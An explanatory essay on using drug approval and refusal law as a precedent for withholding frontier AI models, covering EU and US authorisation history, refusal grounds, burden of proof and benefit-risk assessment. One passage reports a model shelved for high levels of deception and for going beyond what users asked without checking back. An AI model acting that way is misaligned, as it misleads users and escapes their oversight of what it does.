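# Refusing a medicine as a precedent for withholding a frontier AI model

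## What is a marketing authorisation, and why compare it with withholding an AI model?

A marketing authorisation, called approval in the United States, is the official permission a company needs to sell a medicine. A regulator grants or refuses it after examining evidence the company has gathered. If the regulator refuses, the company may not market the product for the use it applied for.

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that new AI models should go through a process and be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA [US Food and Drug Administration] drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called for an approval system modelled on the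 FDA's.

The comparison with drug approval leaves much open, because drug approval is only one way states deal with dangerous things. Under British workplace law, for instance, an employer may generally carry out hazardous work but must reduce the risk. Anyone who wants a precedent for withholding an AI model from the public has to choose between these two approaches or combine parts of each.

### What the permission covers, and who gives it

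A marketing authorisation belongs to a named product. Under the Council of the European Economic Community's *Council Directive 65/65/EEC* (1965), the first European law on the subject, an applicant had to give the product's name, list its constituents and their quantities, outline the method of preparation, and state the dose, the side effects and the therapeutic indications. An indication is the disease, the patients and the manner of use for which the regulator authorises the medicine. A cancer drug with an authorisation for adults whose earlier treatment has failed has none for children, or for a different tumour, until the company comes back with evidence about them. (Doctors in many countries may still prescribe outside the indication on their own judgement. The company may not promote the drug for such use.)

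A marketing authorisation gives its holder access to a market and little else. In the European Union, one authorisation through the central procedure, run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), covers every member state as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each country then decides price and reimbursement for itself, and EMA's *Authorisation of medicines* states that the agency has no role in those decisions. The regulator weighs good and harm across a population, and leaves doctor and patient to decide whether that patient should take the drug. Under the 1965 directive, authorisation did not affect the manufacturer's civil and criminal liability. EMA and the national authorities keep collecting reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and can restrict its use or suspend it years later.

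The company that wants to sell the medicine applies for authorisation, pays a fee and funds most of the research, which usually moves from the laboratory to three phases of trials in people. The first phase involves a few volunteers or patients, and the second a fairly small group with the disease, mainly to find the right dose. The third compares the medicine with other treatments in a larger group. EMA also expects the applicant to submit any other existing data, including published studies, and a plan for managing and monitoring the risks once the medicine is in wider use. The regulator therefore judges evidence that comes largely from the party with the most to gain. As a safeguard, law and international standards, rather than the applicant, set the rules for designing, recording and reporting the trials, and EMA can ask for inspections.

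In the EU, EMA evaluates most new and innovative medicines, but the European Commission makes the binding decision because EMA has no power to permit or forbid a sale. National authorities handle most generics and most medicines that people buy without a prescription. EMA's committee for human medicines, the CHMP, has a member from each EU country and from Iceland and Norway. It appoints two members from different countries to lead separate assessments of the same application. The committee questions the company, discusses the answers and votes, reaching consensus in nine cases out of ten. According to *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*, a EUPATI course for patients, the evaluation takes up to 210 days, not counting the time the company spends preparing its answers, and the Commission then has 67 days.

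The arrangement is simpler elsewhere. The FDA both assesses medicines and decides whether to authorise them, as does the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which acts on behalf of ministers. All these authorities must judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms in the patients and the use applied for. Regulators call this judgement the benefit-risk balance.

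### How prior permission arose

Until 1938 a company in the United States could sell a new drug without testing it for toxicity. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee did this with a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that had a good record as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a Massengill salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted the drug as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical then used as an antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments.

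Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats; a later history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), puts the number at 105. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They went through thousands of order slips and tracked down 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after state authorities jailed him. With help from local officials, they recovered 234 gallons and a pint out of 240 gallons. Patients had swallowed the rest, so less than six gallons caused all the deaths.

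The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so it was misbranded. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had sold the same liquid as a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to make sure it was recovered. A few simple tests on animals would have shown beforehand that the product was poisonous, but no law required them.

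A bill to replace the old statute had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths got it passed, and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Clarke explains in *50 Years* that a company could begin selling 60 days after filing its papers if the FDA had not objected. FDA's *Part II*, the agency's own history, therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it calls this pre-market approval.

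The thalidomide case showed the weakness of that rule. Doctors in many countries prescribed the drug, a sedative, for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when the American application, under the brand name Kevadon, reached Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA. Kelsey found the safety data incomplete and held to that view despite pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children in Europe had missing or shortened limbs.

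The 1938 law kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because a reviewer objected in time. The drug still reached some American patients, because manufacturers routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on patients. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation that starts from this history, cites an FDA figure of 17 abnormal births in the United States.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required manufacturers to prove, through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA's review period grew from 60 days to 180. The most important change for this comparison was that an application no longer took effect automatically and the FDA had to approve it. This moved the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. Before 1962, a drug could reach the market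 because the regulator was too overworked or undecided to act, but under the new law the same inaction kept it off.

Europe followed in January 1965 with the directive already mentioned. Article 3 barred any branded, ready-made medicine from a member state's market unless the competent authority had authorised it. Thalidomide does not appear in the preamble. The primary purpose given there is public health, but the directive was also meant to reduce the differences between national rules that hindered trade within the Community, without holding back the industry. Authorities had 120 days to decide, with 90 more in exceptional cases, and had to refuse a product if any of a short list of grounds applied. The *Community code relating to medicinal products for human use* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2001) consolidated this directive and its successors.

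### A duty to reduce risk

Unlike medicines law, British workplace law lets most employers begin work without anyone's permission. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 places a general duty on employers to protect their workers, and other people whom the work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". A firm that runs a chemical plant or a building site has to find the hazards and add guards, training and procedures until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a standard that takes the cost of each further precaution into account. The duty normally assumes that the work will go on and governs how it is done. Some AI developers describe their own task in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that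 the size of the risk depends on what developers do, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. Yet his list of the choices that matter includes whether developers are willing, or obliged, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. That choice is about whether to go ahead, and a duty to add precautions may not be enough to settle it.

### Not training, withholding and restricting

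A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *Certified Safe* defines the term similarly, by general capability and closeness to the state of the art. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because better ones have arrived. Developers train such a model using very large amounts of data and computation, then decide whether to let others use it and on what terms. People who speak of "stopping" a model may mean any of three decisions.

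A developer can decide not to train a model, or to delay training it. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. During such a delay there is no new model to test or steal, and no one can say with confidence what it would be able to do.

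Withholding comes later, when the model exists and its developer has tested it but does not release it. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Withholding a model does not by itself prevent the developer's own staff from using it. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including inside the firm, first among the difficulties of any approval scheme, and Jain also said that development had to be safe within the company as well as for customers.

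The third decision is to release the model with restrictions on who may use it or for what. MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models* reported that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group of technology companies because the model could find and potentially exploit weaknesses in software. A close counterpart in medicine is the risk minimisation measure, a condition on use such as a test before treatment, a register of patients or a limit on who may prescribe the medicine.

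The earlier decisions also have counterparts in medicine. In the EU, a company needs permission from national authorities to run a clinical trial, separate from the later permission to sell the medicine. Refusing a marketing authorisation resembles withholding a model because the product exists and the developer has already paid to develop and test it, but it still isn't released. One difference is that a medicines regulator refuses someone else's product, while OpenAI withheld its own model, much as a drug company may drop a candidate before applying for authorisation.

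Proposals for approval regulation would bring in that outside judge. *Certified Safe* uses the term for rules under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Its scheme borrows more from aircraft certification than from the FDA. It applies above a high threshold of computation and requires separate approvals for training and deployment. The regulator first authorises training. During training, the regulator and developer settle the requirements for release and the experiments to test them. If the finished model passes, the regulator sets the conditions on which the developer may deploy it.

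American policy has not gone that far. In June 2026, after Hassett's remarks, an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers work with the government to examine the cybersecurity implications of new models before public release (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the result might be an "FDA for AI" in practice. It complained that models had gone through evaluation, disappeared from the market and come back without anyone outside knowing what had made them too dangerous, or what would make them safe enough. This complaint has force even for people who support vetting, because a government with the power to refuse a model needs a test by which developers and everyone else can judge when it should do so.

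Medicine and the workplace offer two candidates for that test. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and built the safeguards it knows how to build, but testing finds them inadequate. By analogy with medicines, the model would stay unreleased until somebody showed that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risks. By analogy with the workplace, the developer would have to take every further reasonably practicable precaution, but it is less clear what should happen if those precautions run out and the danger remains. Which of the two gives better grounds for refusing the model itself, rather than only asking more of its developer?

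## On what legal grounds is a medicine refused or withdrawn?

EU and US law both list grounds on which a regulator must refuse a medicine, and both lists focus heavily on what the company has failed to prove. A regulator can refuse a medicine without finding it dangerous if the company's evidence leaves that question unanswered, and under several of the grounds it must refuse.

### The European grounds

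Article 26 of the 2001 Community code lists the grounds for refusing a medicine that goes through national authorities. An authority must refuse if, once it has checked the application, it is clear that the benefit-risk balance is not favourable. It must also refuse if the applicant has not substantiated the medicine's efficacy well enough, if the ingredients or their quantities differ from those declared, or if the documents fall short of the code's requirements. The applicant is responsible for the accuracy of the documents.

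Any one of these grounds is enough. A medicine may work and still fail because its side effects are too severe for the disease it treats. A harmless medicine fails if nobody has shown that it works. The ground about composition requires no weighing of benefit against risk, because if the tablet differs from the one described in the file, the trials tested a different product.

Most new medicines take the central route, which is governed by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004). Under Article 12, the Commission must refuse a medicine if "it appears that the applicant has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated" its quality, safety or efficacy. It must also refuse if the documents are incorrect or if the label or leaflet breaks the rules. The wording is a little stricter on the applicant than Article 26, which requires it to be "clear" that the balance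 is unfavourable. This difference has probably decided few cases, because an authority with doubts about safety can usually describe them as a gap in the company's evidence.

Elevidys, a gene therapy for the fatal muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, illustrates the efficacy ground. The CHMP recommended against approving it in 2025 because the main trial had not shown that treated boys moved better after a year than untreated ones. The disease has few treatments and families had good reason to want the drug, but neither fact could make up for the missing evidence. A refusal under the centralised procedure bars a product from the whole EU, and the reasons must be made public.

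The lists also bind the regulator. Article 126 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the Community code, allows an authority to refuse, suspend or revoke an authorisation only on the grounds the directive contains, and the 2004 regulation has an equivalent for central authorisations. An authority therefore cannot refuse a medicine because it costs too much or because doctors already have enough drugs of the same kind. Norway's law used to let its regulator turn down medicines for which it saw no medical need, but the country gave up that rule on joining the European Economic Area in 1994. The directive leaves member states free to keep their own laws against contraceptives or drugs that cause abortion, so a state can act on moral objections without its medicines regulator having to pretend that such a product is unsafe.

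A closed list of legal grounds gives companies some protection against a refusal whose real reason is not on the list. It also addresses much of the Cato Institute's complaint about the secretive vetting of AI models.

### The 2026 reform

The EU has just adopted replacements for both laws. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the Official Journal published Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 on 3 December, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The new laws enter into force on 23 December, but most provisions apply only from December 2028.

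Article 47 of the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), in the final compromise text dated February, lists the new grounds for refusing national authorisations. Article 15 of the companion regulation, whose text is on the Dutch official publications site officielebekendmakingen.nl, does the same for central authorisations. The two lists are now nearly identical. Both include an unfavourable benefit-risk balance and a failure to demonstrate quality, safety or efficacy, which the old laws had divided between them. The new texts also drop the old requirement that the matter be clear, so an authority must refuse if "the view is taken" that a ground applies.

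The main addition is an environmental ground for refusal. Under the outgoing rules, a company had to assess what its medicine would do to rivers and soil, but the recitals to a 2004 amendment stated that this impact should not be a criterion for refusal. Under the compromise text, an authority must refuse a medicine if the environmental risk assessment is incomplete or poorly substantiated, or if the company has not dealt sufficiently with the risks it identified.

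The medicine may still go on sale, with conditions attached, if the company justifies the gaps in its assessment and the authority is satisfied that later studies or protective measures can deal with them. This exception weakens the new ground for refusal considerably, and it is hard to imagine an authority turning down an important cancer drug because of its effect on fish. But the change does extend the grounds for refusal to harm beyond the patient. Medicines law had touched on such harm before, mainly through risks to public health such as antibiotic resistance. Many of the fears about frontier models likewise concern harm to people who never use them.

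### The American grounds

In the United States, section 505(d) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists seven grounds on which the FDA must refuse a new drug. (Vaccines, antibodies and other biological products come under a separate statute, which requires them to be safe, pure and potent.) Several of the seven deal with missing proof of safety, and their overlap is useful, whether or not it was intended.

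The FDA must refuse to approve a drug if the company's studies do not include adequate tests, by all methods reasonably applicable, to show whether the drug is safe for the uses on its proposed label. If the tests are adequate, the FDA must still refuse when the results show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. It must also refuse if, after considering the application and anything else it knows about the drug, it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe. A company could run every test that anyone had thought of and still be refused on this last ground, because the FDA might still not know enough.

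A medicine can be refused or withdrawn for lack of "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning the well-controlled studies that Congress has required since 1962. The FDA traditionally read the phrase as requiring at least two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has expressly allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The other grounds are inadequate manufacturing, a false or misleading label, and failure to supply patent information, which is a commercial matter unrelated to health.

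The benefit-risk balance is not one of the seven grounds, but the FDA applies it through its interpretation of the word "safe". Because no effective drug is harmless, the agency treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. This makes the American test much the same as the European one. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for assessing benefits and risks, but added that this instruction did not change the criteria for approval.

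### From application to refusal

In the EU, most of the argument takes place before the CHMP votes. The committee normally spends at least 80 of its 210 assessment days analysing the scientific data. It sends the company a list of questions around day 120 and a second list, of unresolved issues, around day 180. The clock stops while the company prepares its replies. Questions that would block authorisation if left unanswered are called "major objections", so a company at risk of refusal usually knows months before the vote.

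According to EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026), the committee issues a negative opinion if it cannot agree that the benefit-risk balance is positive, so an unresolved split counts against the applicant. The company has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days from receiving the opinion to submit detailed grounds. The committee then has another 60 days to reconsider, with a different member leading the assessment. The company can make new arguments about the evidence but cannot add a new trial, because the committee considers only data that existed when it gave its first opinion.

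Re-examination sometimes changes the result. In March 2025, the committee recommended against approving Kisunla, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In July, it recommended approval for a narrower group, excluding patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk.

The final opinion goes to the Commission, which has 15 days to draft a decision and must explain in detail any departure from the committee's view. Member states normally get 22 days to comment. If one of them raises an important scientific question that the committee has not addressed, the application goes back to EMA. The Commission nearly always follows the opinion, but in 2012 it refused Orphacol, a treatment for two rare liver disorders, although the committee had supported authorisation. The manufacturer sued, the EU's General Court annulled the refusal the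 following year, and the Commission authorised the medicine within months.

American procedure has an extra stage that keeps most disputes from becoming refusals. When the FDA finishes its review and cannot approve a drug, it sends a complete response letter describing the deficiencies it found and, where possible, what the company could do about them. The application stays open, and the company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for the opportunity of a hearing. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

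The formal process in section 505(d) starts only if a company insists on a hearing. The FDA then either approves the drug or gives notice that it proposes to refuse it, and the company has 30 days to say whether it wants to be heard. The agency can still deny a hearing if it finds no genuine dispute of fact. Vanda Pharmaceuticals used this process for tasimelteon, a sleep drug that it wanted to sell for jet lag. It received a complete response letter in 2019 and asked for a hearing, but the FDA refused the application without holding one. In August 2025, six years after the letter, the federal appeals court in Washington set that order aside. Most companies would rather spend the money on another trial than on such a long procedural dispute.

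### Suspending, revoking and varying

An authorisation can also end after the medicine has reached patients. Under Article 116 of the European directive, authorities must suspend, revoke or vary it if they consider that the medicine is harmful or lacks efficacy, that its benefit-risk balance is not favourable, or that its composition is not as declared. They may also act if the supporting documents are wrong or the company has not met a condition of the authorisation. A variation changes the terms, for example by removing an approved use. A suspension takes the medicine off sale until the company resolves the problem, while a revocation ends the authorisation.

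Article 117 covers stock already in pharmacies and warehouses. It requires member states to prohibit supply of the medicine and withdraw it from the market on much the same grounds, plus failures of manufacturing control. They can limit the measure to particular batches. In exceptional cases they can let patients already taking the medicine continue for a while, since stopping a drug abruptly may be dangerous.

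The EU can act quickly by suspending a medicine provisionally while regulators examine the data. The CHMP recommended this in September 2024 for Oxbryta, a drug for sickle cell disease. Pfizer had decided just before this to withdraw the drug worldwide. In 2025 the CHMP recommended keeping the suspension in place because, as EMA reports, recent trials had shown more sudden pain episodes and more deaths among patients taking Oxbryta.

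The American counterpart, section 505(e), requires the FDA to withdraw approval, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, if experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe. The FDA must also withdraw approval if new evidence, read together with the old, means that the drug "is not shown to be safe", or if new information leaves the drug without substantial evidence that it works. An untrue statement of material fact in the application is also a ground for withdrawal.

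Hearings take time, so Congress included an emergency power. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary may suspend approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. Only the Secretary may use this power; even the head of the FDA may not. Joseph Califano, who held the equivalent office in 1977, used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood, and this is apparently the only time it has been used. Because it requires a cabinet member's personal decision, the power is mostly theoretical, and in practice the FDA persuades companies to withdraw dangerous products themselves.

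### Who has to prove what once the product is on sale

The company bears the burden of proof before a medicine is authorised. It is less clear whether the company keeps that burden for as long as the medicine is on sale. The leading European answer comes from a dispute over slimming pills.

In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the authorisations of a group of amphetamine-like appetite suppressants, including amfepramone and phentermine. Some of them had been on sale for decades. In December 1996 the Commission had examined the same kind of drugs and let them stay on the market with tighter conditions. By 2000, experts expected slimming drugs to produce lasting weight loss, as set out in new guidelines, but the evidence for these products covered only short periods of treatment. Artegodan, a German company, and several other manufacturers challenged the decision.

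The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, annulled the withdrawals in November 2002, holding that the Commission had lacked the power to order them. It also considered whether the grounds for withdrawal had existed, which is the part of the judgment that people remember. The court reasoned that an applicant for authorisation must prove efficacy and safety, but an authority that wants to withdraw an authorisation must show a ground for doing so, based on new scientific data or information. A change in the experts' criteria is not enough on its own, even if the medical profession agrees with the new criteria.

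The court accepted that where the science is unsettled, an authority can rely on the precautionary principle, which puts public health ahead of economic interests, and act before the danger is proved. The authority must still produce "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about the medicine's safety or efficacy. The burden that shifts to the authority is therefore fairly light, but the Commission could not meet it just by reading the trials it had accepted in 1996 more strictly.

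It is debatable how far the ruling still applies. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in July 2003 solely because the Commission had lacked the power to act, and did not rule on the burden of proof. (Artegodan later sued for compensation and lost, in 2010 and again on appeal in 2012.) The legislature has since made an unfavourable benefit-risk balance a separate ground for withdrawal, whereas the old law referred only to harm, lack of efficacy and false composition. Article 16 of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* also allows EMA to ask the company at any time for data showing that the balance remains favourable, and the company must answer fully and promptly. The manufacturer must therefore again supply part of the proof, although an authority that is dissatisfied with the answer still has to justify any action it takes.

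Until now, a central authorisation has also had to be renewed after its first five years, on the basis of a fresh evaluation of the benefit-risk balance. Under the compromise text of the new regulation, a medicine will normally stay authorised without renewal unless there is a reason to remove it, though the Commission can set a five-year limit at the start for safety reasons.

American courts have divided the burden of proof differently. In *Hess & Clark v. FDA*, a 1974 case about a hormone implanted in livestock to make them grow, the appeals court in Washington held that the agency must first present new evidence that calls the product's safety into question. If it does, the manufacturer must prove again that the product is safe. The words "not shown to be safe" in section 505(e) also suggest that the manufacturer bears this burden. An American company whose drug comes under serious suspicion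 is therefore closer to the position of a new applicant than a European company is, at least under the reasoning in *Artegodan*.

In both the United States and Europe, a medicines regulator's position is strongest before the first sale, when it can refuse a medicine because a question about it is unanswered. A government that lets developers release frontier models freely and asks questions later gives up that advantage.

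### Counting refusals and withdrawn applications

Formal refusals are rare. In 2025, by EMA's count, the CHMP gave 104 positive opinions on new medicines and seven negative ones, so about 6% were negative. Companies withdrew another 22 applications. The CHMP gave 89 positive opinions in 2022, 77 in 2023 and 114 in 2024.

The 6% understates how often new medicines are refused, because nearly half of the 104 positive opinions were for copies of existing medicines. Forty-one were for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, and ten were for generics. Copies are easier to approve because the original medicine is already known to work, and since 2005 the committee has approved 165 of the 181 biosimilar applications it has assessed. Only 38 of the positive opinions were for new active substances. Comparing the seven refusals with those 38 gives a refusal rate of roughly 16%,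 but this is imprecise because at least one of the seven, atropine eye drops for short-sighted children, uses a very old substance. The other refusals included Elevidys and treatments for Alzheimer's disease, Huntington's disease and two rare cancers. Patients with these conditions have few options, and trials of new treatments often fail.

Withdrawn applications matter more than refusals for the comparison with AI, because a company that expects a negative opinion has good reason to withdraw first. A refusal is public and bad for the share price, while a company that withdraws can cite a change in strategy. Together, the 22 withdrawals and seven refusals mean that 29 of 133 applications, or about 22%, did not end in a recommendation. That is an upper bound on the share the regulator stopped, since some companies do withdraw for commercial reasons and others come back later with better data.

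European law limits how much a company can hide by withdrawing an application. If it withdraws before the committee has given its opinion, it must tell EMA why, and EMA publishes the reasons and any assessment report, with commercial secrets removed. But companies have also been able to withdraw after a negative opinion. In December 2021 the CHMP gave a negative opinion on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had approved six months before. Its maker, Biogen, asked for a re-examination but withdrew the application in April 2022 before the committee had finished, so the Commission never issued a refusal.

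Under the new regulation, as published on officielebekendmakingen.nl, an applicant would no longer be able to withdraw on its own initiative once the committee has given its opinion. But some applications that the regulator stops would count as withdrawn. If the committee finds within 90 days that the data are too poor or immature to assess, EMA can set a deadline for fixing them and end the examination if the company misses it. The application is then treated as withdrawn. Comparisons of European figures from before and after 2028 will have to allow for both changes.

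Re-examination also removes some initial refusals from the record. The committee first decided against Kisunla, but the drug is counted among the 104 positive opinions for 2025 and not among the seven negative ones. An application also counts as a success if it ends with a much narrower indication than the company wanted.

In the United States the official statistics are even less help, because the FDA usually turns down a medicine with a complete response letter, which is not legally a refusal. Its drug centre approved 37 novel drugs in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, but there is no meaningful matching series of formal refusals. For years the agency did not publish complete response letters, so companies could describe them as they liked. Lurie and colleagues, FDA staff writing in the *BMJ* in 2015, compared 61 of the letters with what the companies had announced. In 11 cases the company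 had issued no press release, and in another 13 the release matched none of the reasons in the letter. In July 2025 the FDA put about 200 letters online, nearly all for products it had since approved. That September it added 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and said it would publish new letters promptly.

Sacks and colleagues, also at the FDA, give a better idea of the true rate. They followed 302 applications for new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them at the first attempt and another 71 after one or more resubmissions, with a median delay of 435 days. The remaining 80, about a quarter of the total, were still unapproved when the study ended in 2013, even though the agency almost never formally refuses an application. Nearly half of the drugs that failed at first were later approved.

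Most drugs that fail do so before their makers apply for approval. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 8% of those entering the first phase of human trials won approval, compared with about 91% of those that reached the FDA as an application. Biology accounts for much of the difference, and money for some of it. But companies also know the grounds for refusal when they plan their trials, and a company whose trial has failed seldom spends more money on an application. For the same reason, a count of refusals would miss OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

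## How does a regulator decide that a medicine's benefits do not outweigh its risks?

A regulator must refuse a medicine whose benefit-risk balance is unfavourable, but neither European nor American law specifies how to assess that balance. Regulators used to reveal little about how they did it. When EMA's committee recommended the cancer drug Taxotere in 1995, its published explanation was that members had agreed the application contained sufficient clinical data. Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, used that explanation to show drug companies how much practice had changed. EMA and the FDA now both set out the evidence in a fixed order so that outsiders can see the basis for a decision, but people still do the weighing.

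### EMA's effects table

EMA tried out an "effects table" in 2013 and 2014 and has put one in its reports on new medicines since early 2015. Each row covers one good or bad effect. The columns give a short description, the unit, the results with the medicine and with the comparison treatment, and the strength of the evidence with its main uncertainties. In its current template, EMA (2025) tells assessors to list fewer than ten effects, ideally fewer than seven, and only those that contribute to the conclusion.

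The first table that EMA published, in June 2015, was for lenvatinib, a thyroid cancer drug. In its trial, 261 patients received the drug and 131 received a placebo. The median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was 18.3 months with lenvatinib and 3.6 months with the placebo. It was less clear whether patients lived longer, because those on placebo could switch to the drug. The best estimate was a 20% lower death rate, but the data were compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 12% increase. Severe high blood pressure affected 43% of patients on lenvatinib, compared with 4% on placebo, and 2.3% (about six people) died of side effects, compared with none on placebo.

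The EU authorised lenvatinib. The table does not show how many months without tumour growth make up for a 2.3% chance of dying from the treatment. The committee had to decide that itself, and Kouroumalis's slides refer to "subjective value judgments".

When EMA asked for comments during the pilot, users found the table clear but were only partly convinced that it avoided oversimplifying. They complained that each assessor chose which effects to include, and that the table did not reflect how the committee interpreted the data. Kouroumalis also gives examples of double counting. One table for an arthritis drug listed lasting remission and lasting low disease activity as separate benefits, although a patient in remission has low disease activity by definition. Anyone who compared the number of benefits with the number of risks would have counted the same improvement twice.

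The two lead assessors then write separate accounts of which effects matter most and why, and the committee merges them into one position. Under the EMA template, the assessors begin with efficacy. The main benefits should normally be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. An assessor who accepts a benefit that isn't significant has to justify this thoroughly. They discuss how important each effect is to patients only after this. They should quantify the trade-off "if possible", so in practice they can choose not to.

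### The FDA's framework

The FDA uses a grid with four rows: the condition, the current treatment options, the benefit, and the risk together with ways of managing it. For each row, reviewers record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. A final summary brings the rows together.

Two of the four rows are about the disease and its existing treatments, and a reviewer fills them in before assessing the drug. A risk of liver failure that would rule out a hay fever tablet may be tolerable in a drug for a lethal cancer. According to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the agency may accept greater risk when patients have no other treatment, and is likely to accept less when safer treatments exist or when healthy people will take the medicine to prevent a disease. The same factors affect how much uncertainty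 it accepts. For a serious rare disease, it may accept a smaller trial, but the company must still supply substantial evidence that the drug works.

The grid contains many numbers, such as how many patients improved, how many were harmed and how precisely the trial measured both. Reviewers must use their judgment to decide whether a change in a blood test will lead to longer life, whether results from closely monitored volunteers will hold in ordinary clinics, and how bad one outcome is compared with another. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment".

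Doubt about the evidence is normal even for medicines that regulators support. In *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025) reviewed EMA's reports on 64 cancer medicines that received a positive opinion and counted 263 uncertainties, about four per medicine. They found that assessors had no detailed guidance on how to describe these uncertainties. From a remark such as "overall survival is uncertain", a reader cannot learn why, by how much, or what anyone intends to do about it.

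### An invented example

In this invented example, a company tests a pill to prevent strokes on 32,000 people with an irregular heartbeat for a year, giving half of them a placebo. For every 10,000 patients, 400 have a stroke on placebo and 280 on the pill, so the pill prevents 120 strokes. It also causes 30 fatal bleeds. (To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody on placebo bleeds to death.) Because the trial is large, the 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the ranges of true values that fit the results) are fairly narrow, at 80 to 160 strokes prevented and 20 to 40 fatal bleeds caused.

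Let *w* be the number of strokes that would be as bad as one fatal bleed. The net benefit, measured in strokes, is then 120 − 30*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below 4. A regulator who thinks a fatal bleed is as bad as two strokes gets a net benefit of 60 strokes, while one who agrees on every fact in the file but thinks a fatal bleed is as bad as six strokes gets a net harm of 60.

The break-even point depends on where the true figures fall within their uncertainty ranges. If the pill prevents 80 strokes and causes 40 bleeds, it does more good than harm only if *w* is below 2. If it prevents 160 strokes and causes 20 bleeds, the limit is 8. This range is somewhat too wide, because both figures are unlikely to be at their worst at once. A regulator who sets *w* at 3 would approve the pill on the best estimate but could not rule out net harm.

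Knowing how many of the prevented strokes would have been fatal would settle part of the disagreement. If a quarter would have been, the pill prevents 30 deaths and causes 30, so its net benefit is the 90 non-fatal strokes it prevents. If only a tenth would have been, it prevents 12 deaths and causes 30. That is 18 extra deaths and 108 fewer non-fatal strokes, or six non-fatal strokes prevented for each extra death. Some patients would accept that trade and others would not, and the regulator could not find out which of them is right by running a bigger trial.

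The table shows how the answer changes with the patients, the alternatives and the trial.

| Per 10,000 patients in a year (invented figures) | Strokes prevented | Fatal bleeds caused | Strokes prevented per fatal bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 120 (80 to 160) | 30 (20 to 40) | 4 |
| Patients at much higher risk of stroke | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Patients at much lower risk of stroke | 30 | 30 | 1 |
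| Compared with an older pill | 10 more | 20 more | 0.5 |
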